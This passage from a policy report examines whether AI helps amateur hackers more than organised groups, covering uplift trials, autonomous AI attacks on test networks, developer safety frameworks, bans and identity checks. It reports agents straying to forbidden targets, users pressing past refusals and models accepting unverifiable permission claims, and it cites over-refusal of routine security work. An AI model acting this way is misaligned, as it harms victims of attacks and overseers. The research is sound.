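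Agencies also rely on outside research. Europol cites Unit 42 on AI models adapted for crime, Trend Micro on the ransomware gang DragonForce, and Krebs on Security on the Scattered Spider alliance. These are reasonable sources, but a reader who sees the same claim on a company's website, in Europol's assessment and in a newspaper may mistake one investigation for three. Security companies also know most about their paying customers, who are rarely teenagers or small shops.

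Agencies also have reason to emphasise technological change when they are seeking new powers or a reorganisation. Europol uses its assessment to call for longer data retention, better access to online companies' data and more investment in police AI. In *NCA launches the National Strategic Assessment 2026*, Biggar (2026) said that technology was "no longer simply a tool that criminals use". Computer Weekly's *Technology accelerating crime, boosts case for national police service, says NCA chief* reports that he used the pace of change to argue for a national police service, and he may well be right about that pace. The NCA's finding that cybercriminals had not become more capable in 2025 is more credible because it goes against the agency's interest.

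### A lower barrier doesn't show who gains more

If AI lowers the barrier to entry, some people can now commit crimes that used to be beyond them. Whether amateurs gain more than organised groups also depends on how much the groups gain. As a hypothetical example, if a model let 100 beginners each steal $1,000 a year and saved one scam company $1 million in wages, the barrier would have fallen, but the company would have gained ten times as much as all the beginners together.

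Europol and the NCA assert the first claim, but none of the three agencies asserts the second in these assessments. The NCA comes closest, predicting in a heading that new technologies will enable "less-skilled offenders to operate at scale" over the next five years, but it doesn't compare them with skilled groups. Police in Seoul went further, concluding that large-scale hacking no longer requires a professional organisation. That conclusion is about what one person can now do, and an organisation using the same agents might do much more.

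The agencies may not be able to tell whether AI helps amateurs more than organised criminals. The National Crime Agency says it is "increasingly difficult to determine" whether online offenders work alone, in loose or highly organised groups, or sometimes for a state. To compare the gains from AI, police would need to know this about each offender, as well as what the offender could do before using it. They had both kinds of information about the Seoul ringleader because they caught him and could reconstruct a year of his hacking. They have neither for most of the attacks in autumn 2026.

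## Experiments that measure how much AI helps novices

Police can rarely find out what an offender could have done without AI. Researchers can find this out in an experiment because they choose the participants, check their skills in advance and decide who gets to use an AI model. Experiments are less realistic, however, because participants cannot keep stolen money or go to prison.

### How an uplift trial works

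Researchers recruit people whose skills they know and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use an AI model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, and the researchers compare how many people in each group succeed and how long they take. The assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who don't. In a large enough trial, random assignment spreads these differences evenly, so AI is the most likely explanation for a big gap in the results.

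Participants can't commit real crimes, so researchers give them a substitute task. In hacking trials, this is usually a "capture the flag" challenge, where participants break into a deliberately vulnerable system and prove they succeeded by finding a hidden piece of text. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends checking how closely the substitute resembles the harmful task it stands for.

Researchers also have to allow for a negative result, because a model can waste people's time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

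A trial can show whether AI helps novices by comparing novices who have it with novices who don't. To show whether AI helps novices more than experts, it also needs two groups of experts, one with AI and one without, as in this example with invented figures.

| | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Experts | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

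If AI gives novices a gain of 30 percentage points and experts a gain of 10, statisticians call the 20-point difference the interaction. A trial with novices alone would find the 30-point gain but wouldn't show whether experts gained 10 points or 50. Comparing novices who have AI with experts who don't is no substitute, because real experts will use AI too. Even a trial with all four groups compares only levels of skill. It leaves out the other resources of organised crime, such as money and launderers, because researchers can't recruit a ransomware gang and randomly assign it to work without AI.

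### The number of participants

Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect when there is none. With a two-sided test, which looks for harm as well as benefit, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, the amount the result typically varies by chance. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 per cent test, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent power.

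A yes/no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which it reaches when half the participants succeed. If a trial divides *N* people equally between AI and no AI, the standard error of the difference in success rates is 2 × 0.5/√*N*, or 1/√*N*. Detecting an average gain of 20 points therefore takes

*N* = (2.8 / 0.2)² = 196 people.

For the interaction, each of the four cells holds only a quarter of the participants, and the random errors of all four add up. The standard error doubles to 2/√*N*, so detecting a 20-point difference between the groups' gains takes

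*N* = (2.8 × 2 / 0.2)² = 784 people.

Finding out who gains more from AI therefore takes four times as many people as finding out whether AI helps at all. If the real difference were 10 points, the trial would need 3,136 people. With the invented success rates in the table, the standard deviations are smaller and about 610 people would be enough, but researchers don't know the rates in advance.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a pilot that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, and that these studies should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions can explain why a novice got stuck, but they are much less useful for measuring relative uplift, because closely observing ten people can't establish which group gains more on average.

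### RAND's hacking trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to the question. The researchers work with RAND, a research organisation, and ran the trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and others "technical" but below expert level, attempted three chains of hacking tasks. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half could not.

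On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. This fits the idea that AI narrows skill gaps, but Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence limited because most of their estimates for completing a whole chain were not statistically significant.

If the two skill groups were equal in size and everyone attempted the chain, the standard error of the interaction (the difference between the groups' gains from AI) would be up to 2/√157, or 16 points. The observed difference of 13 points in favour of novices is smaller than that. A 95 per cent interval around it could run from technical participants gaining 18 points more to novices gaining 44 points more. A trial of this size can reliably detect only an interaction of about 45 points or more, so the result hardly favours either side.

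Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI, so these results aren't evidence that AI helps novices and technical people equally with hard tasks. When everyone fails, a trial can't distinguish a model that got people through most of a chain from one that was useless.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that the model gave beginners some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Newcomers to the Com may already get both from experienced members.

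Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing only people who finished may also understate AI's effect on speed. If AI enabled some weak participants to finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed, their times lowered the AI group's average speed.

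Safeguards led models to refuse requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40 per cent of those participants, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured the models as the public could use them in 2025, including the delays that safeguards caused.

### The same challenges a few months later

RAND published these results in May 2026, and they were soon out of date. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a retest of the same challenges with Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas RAND's participants had had eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung.

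Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. They are probably right, and the intruder in Addis Ababa had already broken into real companies with similar instructions. But the operators in the retest were researchers, not novices, and they knew that a solution existed. A beginner who sees an agent stall might assume that the target is secure and give up. One model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, so at least one of the times may be too short.

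If the agent solves every challenge for every user, novices gain more on these tasks only because they started lower. A technical person who would have solved the easiest chain anyway saves only time. Researchers need harder tasks to find out how much an agent helps that person.

### Experienced testers with an agent

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and paired them by experience. They randomly chose one member of each pair to use Claude Code running an inexpensive DeepSeek model, while the other could not use any language model. Each tester had eight hours to explore a simulated company network, part of which could be reached only through other machines.

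| Average per tester, unless stated | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed findings | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Machines and services with a finding | 2.55 | 5.7 |
| Testers who reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Testers who strayed outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The member with AI had more findings and a higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is strong evidence that an agent greatly helps skilled people. The share of testers who reached the internal network rose by 50 percentage points, ten times the gain of RAND's technical participants on their easiest chain. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but the most likely reason for most of the gap is that Yu and colleagues' testers had an agent that could run software, whereas RAND's participants had chatbots. The small gain for technical people in the RAND trial therefore doesn't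 show that AI has little to offer experienced hackers.

The best score came from a tester without AI. AI raised typical performance much more than the best performance, which would be consistent with AI narrowing the skill gap among professionals.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once on its own. It produced 22 findings, more than the average tester with AI, but never got into the internal network. It kept working on one promising system, whereas some human testers had directed the agent to try elsewhere in their own sessions. After the model reported no remaining options, one tester asked it to search more widely and got in. Another tester stopped after a similar report. Persistence may have mattered there as much as expertise, and novices can be persistent too. The trial included no novices, so it is unknown how many would have kept going.

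### Hacking contests

Contests have more participants but provide weaker comparisons. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports figures from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, for 120 teams using AI agents and 958 teams without AI. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, compared with up to 1.4 times across all teams. Weaker teams with AI were 12.5 per cent slower than similar teams without it. This looks like strong evidence that AI favours experts.

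Measured by solve rate, however, the best teams in the same data gained least from AI. The AI teams' advantage was 3.2 times overall but only 1.7 times among the top 5 per cent. Despite the headline about rookies, Hack The Box also found that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges.

Neither reading is reliable, because the article doesn't describe random assignment, and teams that brought agents may have been more capable from the start. Some of the skill groups are also based on the teams' final rankings, so if AI lifted a team of beginners into the top 5 per cent, that team would count as elite and its gain would appear as a gain for experts. A well-designed trial would avoid this by measuring skill before participants use the model.

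In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) asked 41 people, mostly undergraduates, about their skill before following them through a 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges. All of them had an AI assistant, so the study can't measure how much AI helped, but it does show how novices use it. Many wrote vague requests or repeated the same question in the hope of a better answer. A few with little or no knowledge of hacking used the assistant to learn what they needed, and solved challenges they could not otherwise have approached.

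Participants who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while some with moderate hacking knowledge and little experience of AI solved few challenges. The sample was small, and participants rated their own expertise. Still, the finding suggests that being new to hacking is different from being new to AI. A teenager who has used AI agents every day for a year may know little about hacking but still be able to direct an agent that does it.

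### Phishing

The best-known experiment on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link or give up a password, is already old. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Generic phishing emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click the link. Emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient got 54 per cent to click, as did emails that AI researched and wrote by itself. Emails that AI wrote with human help got 56 per cent to click.

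The study randomly assigned recipients rather than senders, so it measured how persuasive the emails were, not how much AI helped the people sending them. It suggests that a novice could use such a system to write emails as persuasive as an expert's, while an expert would save time but gain little persuasiveness. But with about 25 people in each group, a difference of two points is almost no evidence of a real effect. To measure how much more AI helps novices than experts with phishing or fraud, researchers could give a model to half of a group of novices and half of a group of professional testers, ask everyone to write messages, and send the messages to volunteers.

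### What two biology studies add

According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, safety tests rarely measure how much a model adds to what people could do with ordinary tools. Few trials have measured this for hacking, so two biology studies from 2026 are useful as examples of how to design one, though they don't show how much AI helps criminals.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked through practical tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use AI models. The researchers registered their design beforehand, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering result afterwards. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

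The trial had only nine successes in total, so it was unlikely to detect a moderate gain. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, activesite's summary of its trial, reports a positive trend, with the AI group more successful at 16 of 17 smaller parts of the work. The results show that eight weeks with good chatbots did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers, but they do not show that the models were useless.

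*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found, by contrast, that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared. The study didn't test experts with AI, so it can't show whether novices or experts gain more from it. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some novices in the control group secretly used AI, which would make the measured gain too small. They thought this unlikely because most participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, but that also gave participants little incentive to try hard.

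The two studies differed in many ways, but the type of task probably explains much of the gap. A chatbot can answer a written question, but it can't give a beginner the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Novices breaking into a computer also used to have to carry out the advice themselves, but AI agents can now do much of that work. A person, or some other software, still has to persuade a help desk by phone or collect cash.

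Of the studies with human participants, only RAND's includes all four groups.

| Study | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Skilled people without AI | Skilled people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues, hacking | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues, hacking contest | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
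| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The novices' gain in one row can't be compared directly with the experts' gain in another, because the tasks, models and time limits all differ, and any of them could explain the difference between the two gains.

### Network tests without human users

AISI also builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and tests whether a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a weakly defended range called The Last Ones. AISI says the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

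In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range with stronger defences and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

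These results show how quickly models have improved, but they don't measure how much a novice gains. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) notes that AISI did not test how much the models could help a human attacker. The network had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't reflect what ordinary users could do.

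A user's gain also depends on how well the user and the model work together, since a person can improve or worsen the model's results. In Yu and colleagues' trial, skilled people got further into the network with the agent than it got alone. In Tang and colleagues' contest, poor prompting often held back participants who had the assistant, while the best autonomous agent would have come second among the human teams, for $96 in model costs. In the study of computer-based biology, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Someone who lacks the skills for a task may do best to let the agent work alone, and judging by the logs from Addis Ababa, at least one offender seems to have done roughly that.

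As agents improve, tests of agents working alone should become a better guide to what novices can do with them. If an agent breaks into a certain kind of network every time, it raises the chance of success to 100 per cent for anyone using it, whether they previously had a 2 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance. This holds only for that kind of network and for people who can get the model without its safeguards. A skilled group may use the same agent against better-defended targets, where its experts' skills still matter.

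### What the trials leave out

Participants don't behave quite like offenders. Yu and colleagues paid their testers about $150 each, and Tang and colleagues paid $10. RAND's participants stopped after eight hours, whereas a 17-year-old trying to impress a chat group can keep at it for months. Extra time could make AI look more useful, because people learn how to direct it, or less useful, because the control group eventually finds the answer without AI.

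Some participants barely use the model they are given. Many researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, had seen people with AI use it less than expected. Participants may not know, for instance, that they can show a model a photograph of their experiment. Training everyone first reduces the problem, but the trial then measures what trained people can do, which may suit a study of determined offenders better than one of casual ones.

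Control groups in the hacking trials get less help than members of the Com can get, so the trials probably exaggerate how much AI helps such people. The trials can also fail to measure the benefit to a whole group when one member shares a program, as in the Japanese cases. Researchers could measure both effects by assigning AI to whole teams. If each team produced one yes/no result, detecting a 20-percentage-point interaction would take 784 teams, or 3,920 people in teams of five.

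Hacking trials end when a participant gets in or time runs out, so they cover little more than the first stage of a profitable crime. Researchers could add later stages by having actors play the victims in a ransom negotiation. The risk of arrest is harder to imitate, but researchers could count the traces that participants leave. In Yu and colleagues' trial, testers with AI made 505 attempts on forbidden targets, against 8 by those without it. Four people made most of these attempts, but an offender who lets an agent stray in this way may attract attention. If so, AI could make novices more likely to get in but also more likely to be caught.

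Safeguards also differed between trials. RAND's participants faced refusals, AISI switched off its models' cyber safeguards, and Yu and colleagues chose a model that rarely interrupted authorised work. Since refusals seem to hinder novices more than programmers, a trial without safeguards may overstate how much more novices gain than programmers from a public model. Such a trial is a better guide to open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. A trial could test how safeguards affect this gap by giving some participants the protected version and others the unprotected one, but it would need even more people.

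New models will keep arriving faster than researchers can run large trials. Results from control groups should stay useful for longer, because people without AI improve much less each year. Researchers could keep the challenges secret, reuse the control results and test each new model on a new group of novices and experts. They would lose some of the protection of random assignment, since the new recruits might differ from the old ones, but they could publish before the model was obsolete.

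## What follows for model release and monitoring

Once a developer knows what a model can do, it decides before release how much of that ability to offer and to whom. After release, it looks for misuse and bans the people responsible. Which criminals gain most from AI matters at both stages, because a refusal that turns a beginner away may delay a professional by only an hour, and a ban does little to stop a gang that can buy another account.

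### How developers define cyber risk

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the frameworks of six of its members in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It concludes that most of the frameworks focus on help for low-skilled attackers and rarely discuss highly skilled groups, even though such groups could do the most harm.

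That description fits Microsoft better than it fits OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The table below draws on the forum's comparison, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | Ability that counts | Whose gain counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, middle tier | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | "Small organizations" |
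| OpenAI, top tier | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Anyone who can set the goal |
| Google | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Not specified |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not specified |
| Microsoft, top tier | Finding and exploiting major flaws, or new strategies against well-defended targets | A low-skilled person for the first, a well-resourced expert for the second |

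A crew from the Com and a ransomware gang are both small organisations, so OpenAI's middle tier doesn't distinguish amateurs from organised groups. The bottom tier includes models that give material help to active attacks using known methods, and one of OpenAI's examples is a campaign against several organisations. Most of the amateur break-ins that researchers have documented used known methods, so a model could help with many of them and still be in the bottom tier.

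OpenAI names lower barriers to entry as a risk, but its framework is about severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses. It would take about 26 attacks like the one on Transport for London to reach that sum, based on the agency's own loss figure, and each would be a separate incident. If AI helps amateurs mainly by adding many crimes of modest size, a threshold based on the worst single attack will miss most of the increase. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as an open question how to count help that turns many novices into attackers.

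Google measures how much a model helps compared with a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release a model, it also considers what is already available. If a rival's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This is a sensible way to measure uplift, but if every developer reasons like this, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google says that some safeguards are worth much less unless the whole industry adopts them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

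Anthropic has moved cyber risk away from its main safety policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophes such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and in September the company reported its cyber tests separately from the evaluations under that policy. A second framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with Californian law, covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers. Because that law is about catastrophic risk, the framework is also poorly suited to smaller crimes, such as a teenager breaking into one company.

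Under its voluntary safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security rules. The Critical level is defined by what a model can do when given only a general goal, so it should cover the models that would help beginners most, but not the weaker ones they have used so far.

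### Restricted release and verified access

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Nolan (2026) reports that the company wanted to give defenders more time to secure their systems. About 200 organisations could use the model, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic later released a public version called Fable, which has the same parameters as Mythos but stricter safeguards. One safeguard checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and another then assesses the exchange. Fable either refuses a suspicious request or passes it to a weaker model.

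Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, which the safeguards should always block.
- **High-risk work**, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in. Professionals do this every day, but Anthropic blocks it in Fable until it can better restrict access to people it trusts.
- **Low-risk work**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow much of this but still blocks a large part of it as a safety margin.
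- **Harmless work**, such as fixing known flaws or studying an attack after it has happened.

The second and third categories hinder professionals. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that in its own tests, Fable blocked routine security work that would not help an attacker. In its *System Card* (2026), published in September with version 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards still block some harmless requests, though fewer than when Fable first came out. Everyone can now use the model to look for flaws in source code, which mainly helps people who have the code, usually its owners.

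Verified access is meant to solve this problem. Anthropic gives vetted people and organisations the less restricted Mythos, and in September it said it would soon relax the cyber safeguards for those who pass its Cyber Verification Program. CyberScoop reports plans to widen access, including to US federal agencies. OpenAI introduced a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for an imaginary developer, would require identity checks before anyone could use a model's advanced hacking abilities. This requirement would apply to models that can succeed half the time on hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours.

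Vetting users will probably stop a lone beginner more reliably than an organised group, which can set up a company with a website and a plausible reason to test networks. Vetting also excludes some honest people. A large bank can easily prove that it employs security staff, but a freelancer or a volunteer who looks after a charity's computers may find it harder to prove that they do security work. A 16-year-old who enters hacking contests is unlikely to qualify.

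There is little evidence that restricted release works. Anthropic's September report includes no cases of malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which is encouraging. But Fable was public for only part of the period the report covers, Anthropic can report only what it detects, and older models were good enough for offenders such as the man in Addis Ababa. If Fable passes a request to a weaker model and that model answers it, a beginner may lose very little.

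### What a six-month delay buys

Restricting a model only works until someone releases a similar one without restrictions. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has grown since AISI's estimate. For general AI capability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

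*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had made it pointless to debate who should get Mythos. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) complains that Mythos 5 was still invitation-only while GLM-5.3, which it rates as equally capable, was free for anyone to download.

This goes too far, because frontier models can improve a lot in a few months. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into AISI's hardest simulated network, but the two Astra models from later that year did. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so if Epoch AI's estimate holds, a downloadable model with the same ability might appear around the middle of 2027. Until then, OpenAI can still refuse requests and ban users.

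The harm prevented by delaying a model's release depends on what defenders do with the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would allow 1,000 extra break-ins a month. Half rely on flaws that defenders fix at a steady rate over a year, and half on weaknesses that nobody fixes, such as forgotten control panels and reused passwords.

| | Fixable flaws | Weaknesses nobody fixes |
|---|---|---|
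| Break-ins per month at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Total in the first year, no delay | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Total in the first year, six-month delay | 750 | 3,000 |
| Per month after the first year | 0 | 500 |

A six-month delay permanently prevents 2,250 break-ins through fixable flaws, or three-quarters of the total. For the other flaws it prevents 3,000, but break-ins then continue at the same rate as without the delay. Amateurs who pick easy targets probably depend more on this second kind of flaw. Judging by what Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw in autumn 2026, many victims don't take even basic precautions. Delay therefore helps most against skilled groups that attack well-defended companies, and less against people who attack indiscriminately.

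Amateurs also seldom use frontier models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. It was only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7, which is more recent than the model used in Addis Ababa. An offender can therefore probably already download a model about as useful as the Addis Ababa one. No developer can ban him from it, and holding back the next closed model does not affect his access. Such models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

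The largest open-weight models can be downloaded, but they need expensive hardware to run, so many people rent access from hosting companies. These companies could monitor customers and close accounts. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how the EU's AI Act and its code of practice deal with open-weight models. Rules for hosts would mainly stop casual users, since an organised group can buy its own servers.

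### How developers find and ban offenders

Anthropic has published the most detail about its bans. It found the 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse through automated safeguards and its own investigators. It says these were only some of the accounts it banned over the year. Their users were most often preparing for an attack, for example by writing malicious software. Anthropic has since adjusted its automated checks to look for behaviour typical of the most dangerous users. OpenAI lists similar methods, including automated detection, human review and investigations, and Google lists account moderation.

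A person whose account is banned can open another, as Bradley Cadenhead of 764 did when he lost Discord accounts. The most useful measure of whether bans work would be how many banned users return, but AI developers don't publish that number.

A loose network is harder to monitor than a gang with a long campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators review an account only after ten suspicious requests. They would review one person who makes 40 requests, but not 20 members of a chat group who make two each, even if the members are working on the same attack. If one member then shares the finished program, as in the Japanese cases, most of the people who use it will never have asked a model for anything suspicious.

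Stolen access makes monitoring harder. Anthropic reports that in one series of attacks by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, an offender took a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. To the developer, this would at first have looked like activity by an existing business customer. Blocking the key stops the attack but also cuts off the victim, and the offender can move on to another key. Customers could help by watching for unexpected use, because they know better than the developer what their staff normally do.

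Many of the requests criminals make also look ordinary. Debugging code and running cloud systems are on Anthropic's list of harmless work, but criminals need both. Someone who asks for a polite script for a call to an IT help desk could be training new staff. Fraud and deceptive calls that don't involve malicious software fall outside Fable's cyber safeguards, although Anthropic has separate safeguards for some of these uses. The cyber safeguards would therefore miss much of what Scattered Spider did on the phone and most of what a sextortion ring does.

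A model can't check whether a user's excuse is true. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of permission somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. This makes it more useful to vet users beforehand and to review their requests over days instead of one at a time. Anthropic now keeps Fable requests for 30 days for such reviews. Mishcon de Reya thinks this retention may deter users who care about privacy, which would include lawyers and doctors as well as criminals. Monitoring probably works best against people who use one account for a long time under something like their own name, including careless beginners and some organised offenders.

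### Identity and age checks

Google DeepMind lists user verification among the safeguards it may use, and the vetted programmes depend on it. Developers could go further and check the identity of everyone who uses an AI agent. That would make it easier to link a banned person's accounts and would discourage people who only want to see what happens.

One of the Rakuten boys said they had chosen the company because its identity checks were lax, which is the best evidence that offenders notice such checks. This suggests that checks turn some people away, but also that these people may go to a less careful provider. The boys got in with other people's logins, which checks on new customers would not have stopped. More capable offenders can pass the checks themselves. The Russian-speaking extortionist in Anthropic's report had bots that opened verified accounts, and the National Crime Agency has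 found offenders using AI-made documents. Universal checks would therefore stop casual amateurs much more than organised groups.

Checking every user's identity would reduce honest users' privacy. A company that stores millions of identity documents is also a tempting target for the people it wants to exclude. Checking only users who ask for high-risk help would put far fewer documents at risk.

Age checks are a poor way to prevent hacking. At the start of 2026, Anthropic required users of its Claude app to be at least 18, while OpenAI allowed users as young as 13 with a parent's permission. In January, OpenAI began estimating from users' behaviour whether they were under 18, to give minors a more protected version of ChatGPT. Adults misclassified as minors can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document.

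Age limits are mainly meant to protect young users, and they may do that well. But they don't stop the many offenders who are already adults, and a determined 15-year-old can borrow an adult's account. They also deprive teenagers who want to learn security work legally of a good way to learn. Age limits make more sense for tools with little legitimate use for children, such as those that create sexual images, though adults' use of these tools needs limits too. No one has published a test of whether age checks reduce hacking by minors.

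### Sharing information and telling the police

The intruder in Addis Ababa used agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI had far fewer logged violations as evidence than Anthropic did. If developers exchanged warnings, a ban by one could prompt the others to investigate. The Frontier Model Forum lists information-sharing as one of the measures that can reduce cyber risk, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate".

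Information sharing between developers should work best against busy offenders who reuse the same servers, stolen keys or methods, but it does little against a beginner who appears once. It can also spread mistakes, so a student whom one company wrongly bans could lose access everywhere. Developers can limit that risk by sharing technical traces, such as the address of a server used in an attack, and withholding names and conversations unless a person has reviewed the case.

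Rules on reporting users to the police are patchier. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house when they become aware of it. For most other crimes, companies set their own rules. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might tell the police when human reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the company had banned the attacker's account without alerting the police. After this became public, OpenAI promised to refer more cases.

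Those rules were written with violence in mind. They could apply to a Com member who asks for help with an attack on someone's home, but hardly to one who wants to break into a shop's website. California's AI safety law requires developers to report serious safety incidents, but this also has little bearing on individual users. A developer that discovers a break-in under way could still warn the victim, which may be more useful than a police report about an unidentified person in another country.

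Automatic referral would be a bad idea because very few users are offenders. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million users are planning a computer crime, and an automated check flags 90 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else (all figures invented). The check would flag 90 offenders and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 of those flagged would be guilty. Many of the innocent people would be security professionals and curious students, because their questions look most like those of offenders.

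Human reviewers can remove most of these errors, but they cost money and have to read private conversations. For a teenager, a mistaken report could mean a police visit, and even a correct one could lead to a criminal record for something a warning might have ended. A sensible rule would reserve police reports for threats to people and signs of a real victim, and use warnings or bans for the rest. Developers could also publish how many users they report, for which crimes and with what result. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the reports catch offenders or mostly trouble innocent people.

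### Would stricter refusals help?

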